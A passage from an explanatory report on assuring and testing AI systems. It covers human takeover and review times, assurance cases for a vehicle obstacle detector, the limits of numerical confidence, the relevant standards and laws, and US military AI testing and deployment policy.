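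People also need time to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of automated driving in 2019 and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. A car on a motorway travels about 80 metres in that time. However, the average is the wrong figure for judging safety, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers asked to take over without any emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers may also take the wheel before they can steer steadily, which took up to 40 seconds in a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues.

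These results rule out an inattentive driver as the fallback for the obstacle detector. A vehicle that detects fog only when a crate is 40 metres away has to brake by itself. A vehicle warned of fog several kilometres ahead could reasonably prompt a person to take over, as long as it could still stop safely if nobody responded.

### Checking AI targeting at speed

Time pressure doesn't always make people accept wrong advice more often. In a 2024 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The study was small, and its participants first made their own estimates, which people who only approve a machine's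 proposals may never do.

Military operators may have less time and more at stake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether the system was right. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested similar judgments in a survey experiment in which 9,000 people in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too readily, while those with the least were slightly averse to it. The participants were members of the public, so we can't predict from the result how trained crews would behave, but it suggests that brief training in AI may not be enough.

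In 2026, the US Congress considered whether people can check AI-assisted targeting fast enough. On 16 September, witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, reports after each operation, and independent boards to investigate AI failures.

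Mandatory human verification is useful only if the reviewer has the time and information to find mistakes. Suppose an AI system proposes 60 targets an hour and six analysts split the reviews, which gives them six minutes per target. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the analysts catch 80% of the errors, they approve 10 wrong targets. If haste reduces the share they catch to 20%, they approve 40. Both cases satisfy a rule that requires a person to approve every target.

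The case against slower checks is strongest in missile defence, where people under attack can die because of a minute's delay. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, because commanders can usually reduce the number of targets or add analysts. They can also measure whether the checks work. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see how many their screeners find. Similarly, a military could mix known errors into targeting exercises run at the pace it expects in war. It could also limit the number of proposals to what its analysts can check reliably.

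## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

Test records, failure searches, proofs and monitoring plans cover different parts of what a manufacturer must show before deploying the obstacle detector. An assurance case combines them. It starts with a claim about the system and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. It also records what each step assumes and which events would invalidate it. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) states that under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and objective data support the evidence.

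### A case for clear weather

Suppose the manufacturer wants to use the vehicle only in clear weather, on one route and at no more than 10 metres per second. A separate fog sensor stops the vehicle at the roadside when visibility drops. The main claim is that the vehicle fails to stop for no more than 10 in every 100,000 obstacles, which is the usual limit of 1 in 10,000. Because the brakes and the fog sensor can fail too, the manufacturer allocates 8 of the 10 failures to the detector, 1 to the brakes and 1 to the fog sensor.

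| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fog sensor overlooks at most 1 foggy encounter in 1,000 | It detected the fog in all of 3,000 foggy test encounters | Fog on the route resembles fog in the tests | A new sensor, or more overlooked fog than the claim allows |
| In clear weather, the detector misses at most 8 obstacles in 100,000 | It missed no more than 5 in 131,400 clear encounters | Test roads and obstacles resemble those on the route | A new network, camera or route, or too many misses in service |
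| After a detection, the vehicle fails to stop in time at most once in 100,000 encounters | A proof that it stops within 17 metres, and records of brake failures | The detector reports obstacles at 40 metres, and working brakes slow the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second squared | Worn brakes or a higher speed |

About 1,000 of every 100,000 encounters on the route are foggy, so a sensor that overlooks 1 in 1,000 foggy encounters overlooks about one per 100,000 encounters overall. The manufacturer counts that encounter as a missed obstacle. This is pessimistic, but it means the case doesn't depend on how well the detector works in fog.

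Engineers use the failure search to test the assumptions, not to supply any of these numbers. If a simulated search shows that the detector misses crates in low sun, the manufacturer can retrain the network and repeat the 131,400 encounters, or exclude low sun from the operating envelope and add a way to recognise it.

If the manufacturer removes the fog sensor and claims the same limit for all weather, the test record no longer supports the detector's miss rate, because none of the 131,400 encounters took place in fog. The new claim is also false. At the miss rates in the first section, the detector would miss about 5 obstacles in fog and 5 in clear weather out of every 100,000 encounters, which leaves no allowance for brake failures.

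One premise of the stopping proof also no longer holds. The algebra is still correct, but it assumes detection at 40 metres. If the network detects a crate in fog only at 15 metres, the vehicle may hit it. An assessor who saw only a passed test and a valid proof could overlook both problems, so the case has to state its assumptions next to the evidence.

### A published example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator. The case covers only single-lane country roads, speeds up to 70 kilometres per hour, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather. Even so, the University of York process it followed required 34 documents, datasets and other items.

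The network had to be 93% accurate for pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. The team took the 93% from an example in the York guidance and then checked that it suited their system. Another requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the network misses a pedestrian in at most one image. If misses are independent, this is stricter than the 7% limit, because a network that missed 7% of images would miss two or more out of five in about 4% of sequences. To meet the requirement, it could miss only about 3% of images.

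SMIRK also has a monitor for unfamiliar images, which prevents braking when an image doesn't resemble the training data. This makes sense for a driver-assistance system, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but can't undo an unnecessary sudden stop. In a driverless vehicle, the same monitor could suppress braking in fog, with no driver to brake instead. A developer who reuses evidence from another system therefore has to check what that system's fallback was.

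### When evidence expires

Evidence can become outdated even if nobody changes the system. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give the example of self-driving cars in a joint draft on verifying AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). Developers tested the cars among human drivers, but as more cars drive themselves, traffic will differ from the traffic in those tests.

More often, the developer changes something. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse, whenever a military retrains a model. For an airline's refund agent, a new language model would invalidate most of the test record. Replacing the booking tool might invalidate only the tests that used it, provided the agent's behaviour elsewhere doesn't depend on the tool. The assurance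 case helps engineers trace such effects. On the obstacle detector, a new camera would invalidate the record of 131,400 encounters but not the brake records.

Monitoring a system in the field can update the evidence or show that it no longer holds. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators give earlier warning.

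Suppose a fleet of vehicles with the obstacle detector has 20,000 clear encounters a day and misses one obstacle a day. If an update doubles the miss rate, the company will need about ten days to distinguish the change from bad luck, and by then the vehicles will have missed about 20 obstacles. If the radar and camera normally disagree 100 times a day, a rise to 200 would be obvious on the first day. But the company would have to show that disagreements rise when misses do.

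Herd and Heinemann tried to turn such signals into a measure of confidence. They used a simulated car that detects construction cones, a task related to the one in Waymo's recalls. In earlier tests, the car's network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In operation, their software checked ten images at a time and recorded a violation for each image in which the network missed at least half of the nearby cones.

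If the software added each image to the test record as a success or a failure, two violations in ten images would lower the estimated success rate from 95.62% to 95.55%, a drop too small to notice. Herd and Heinemann therefore impose a penalty that immediately moves some belief in the claim to disbelief when violations occur, whereas images without violations raise confidence only gradually. Because the penalty deliberately departs from ordinary probability, their result is more useful as an alarm than as an estimate of the success rate. The simulator also provided the position of every cone, which a real car would have to get from another sensor or from people labeling its recordings.

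Companies also need failure reports for problems that no indicator covers. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. Reports limited to actual harm would leave out useful warnings, such as when Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn.

### Whether assurance cases are one-sided

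The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that the method itself encourages confirmation bias, because people writing a case look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

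Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms of them but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

The main reply is to have the people who write an assurance case also argue against it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a documented search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and a counter-case, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. They value outside review but note that it usually comes late and only periodically. A counter-case for the obstacle detector might be that someone will be hit in clear weather, perhaps because testers used crates as obstacles but the route has cyclists.

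Resolving defeaters can also become paperwork. One proposed measure of confidence counts how many defeaters the authors have resolved. If they have resolved 9 of 10, and the open one is that nobody tested the system around cyclists, they could add 90 trivial defeaters, resolve them all and report 99 of 100. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about this kind of inflation. It recommends recording the severity of each defeater and a written reason for dismissing any, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

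These replies only partly solve the problem. The Nimrod safety case missed key dangers, and a list of defeaters written by the same people might well have missed them too. A search for defeaters is more convincing when a separate team does it and gets credit for finding faults. Abandoning assurance cases wouldn't remove the bias either, since a developer can select favourable test results just as easily without writing down an argument.

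### Whether confidence can be a number

Several methods assign a probability to each piece of evidence and combine these probabilities into one figure for the whole case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered a plausible example instead of a controlled experiment. When Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the examples, they mostly failed or got implausible results.

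Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. They mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and they too were wary of numerical methods. The researchers recruited from their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the whole profession.

Combining the probabilities is difficult even when each one is sound. Suppose a case needs five claims to be true, and each has a 95% probability. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 77%. If they might not be independent, that probability could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The probabilities also come from different sources, since the detector's miss rate comes from a test, while the probability that the route contains no unexpected kind of obstacle is someone's judgement.

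Bloomfield and Rushby agree that one number isn't enough. In later work, they separately assess the support for an assurance case, the arguments against it and the doubts that remain. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies this approach. They still use probabilities to weigh evidence. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried the approach on a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks and found that practitioners have to propose the thresholds themselves.

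Rough numbers can still improve a decision. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the obstacle detector's safety case is sound and that the vehicle therefore misses 1 obstacle in 10,000. If the case is wrong, the assessor thinks the rate could be 1 in 100. The average is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000, and most of that comes from the chance that the case is wrong. Even if the 95% is only roughly right, the manufacturer would gain more by checking its assumptions than by running more of the same tests.

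### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" degree throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The article lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

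These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the detailed technical standards weren't ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment was in force moving the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Even then, Article 15 wouldn't apply directly to the obstacle detector, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. The Act also excludes military systems.

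Two voluntary documents deal with vehicles more directly. Under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, developers should derive requirements for the AI component from the safety needs of the whole vehicle, support them with an assurance argument and keep monitoring after release. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Developers choose the thresholds for their indicators, and an independent assessor checks the case.

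Aviation comes closest to setting a numerical threshold for deployment. A learned component has to fit within the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures for the whole aircraft. EASA's 2024 concept paper lets the applicant choose the network's performance measures. To address uncertainty, it calls for bounds on how much worse a model might do on new data, and for some indication to users of how reliable an output is.

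The general standards are more like lists of methods. The ISO/IEC draft, TS 42119-3, describes proofs, simulation and evaluation, but prescribes no single approach for all systems. It covers calibration error in an informative (non-binding) annex, so a developer could follow the specification without measuring that error. The committee took the draft back in October 2025, and a second version reached the approval stage in February, according to ISO/IEC (2026). In a companion specification on testing, published in November 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) tells testers to choose their methods according to risk.

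NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) describes the method's four stages as setting objectives, designing the measurements, carrying them out and questioning the results. NIST warns in the draft that a score can stop being a good measure once developers aim for it. According to ExecutiveGov, another US government draft, on benchmark tests, recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with the scores.

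| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the required performance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | The provider |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | The developer |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, published in 2023 | The developer |
| EASA guidance | Concept paper of 2024, followed by a formal proposal in November 2025 | The regulator for the aircraft, the applicant for the network |
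| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Second draft | The developer |
| NIST TEVV-Athlon | Draft, with comments closed on 6 October 2026 | The organisation that runs the evaluation |

Letting developers set their own target miss rate makes sense, because a rate that is tolerable in a warehouse could be disastrous on a motorway. But it also lets a developer comply with a weak target. A regulator could reduce this risk without setting one target for everyone, by requiring developers to publish their targets and justify them for each condition, including rare ones such as fog.

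### Testing AI at the Pentagon

The US military has had to build much of its AI testing from scratch. In 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force tested AI with ad hoc methods, and that the Pentagon's independent test office had published no formal guidance on testing AI. No official below the top leadership had the authority to fix this across the Air Force. The Academies recommended that the Air Force put a senior official in charge of AI testing and continue to test systems after deployment.

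Some of the missing guidance arrived in December 2024, when the test office, DOT&E, issued a manual on AI. A guidebook for developmental testing followed two months later. But Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that each service still decides for itself how much evidence an assurance case needs. If the Air Force has certified a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy need not even review that evidence before adapting the model for ships. The Navy would still need some new tests because a ship's turbine is a different environment, but a common standard would let it reuse the evidence that still applies.

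In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common test system, or "evaluation harness", under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, the harness should simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment", attack models automatically, and work on networks with no outside connection. Peck, a defence journalist, adds that it must compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone.

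Reproducible stress would be an improvement because testers could subject two models to exactly the same network failure. But the harness would have the weaknesses of any simulator. A model that copes with a simulated loss of half its messages might still fail when an enemy chooses which messages to block.

The call for a harness came as the Defense Department was pushing to deploy AI faster. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. Courtney notes that security authorisation alone usually takes three to six months. The memo also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

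DOT&E had already shrunk by then. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and said it would weaken oversight.

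The case for speed has some force because, while testers examine a new model, troops keep using an older one that may make more mistakes, or have no help at all. Even critics of the 30-day rule partly agree. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. They object that the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. They also argue that haste can defeat its purpose, because troops learn to avoid a model whose faults nobody has identified.

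In the defence act for 2026, Congress required a team to be set up by June 2026 to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models across the department. A presidential memorandum signed that month made assurance one of its four pillars but, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, did not name an office to provide it or direct any money to it.

A harness could make the 30-day target realistic for some kinds of evidence. Under the zero-failure bound, a model must complete about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Automated tests running 100 tasks an hour would take 30 hours. But six analysts who each worked through 10 realistic cases a day with the model would need 50 working days. Software can't replace those trials, because they measure whether people notice the model's mistakes. The 30-day target is therefore much easier to defend for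 a model that drafts memos than for one that proposes targets, and cutting test staff makes the trials with analysts harder to run.
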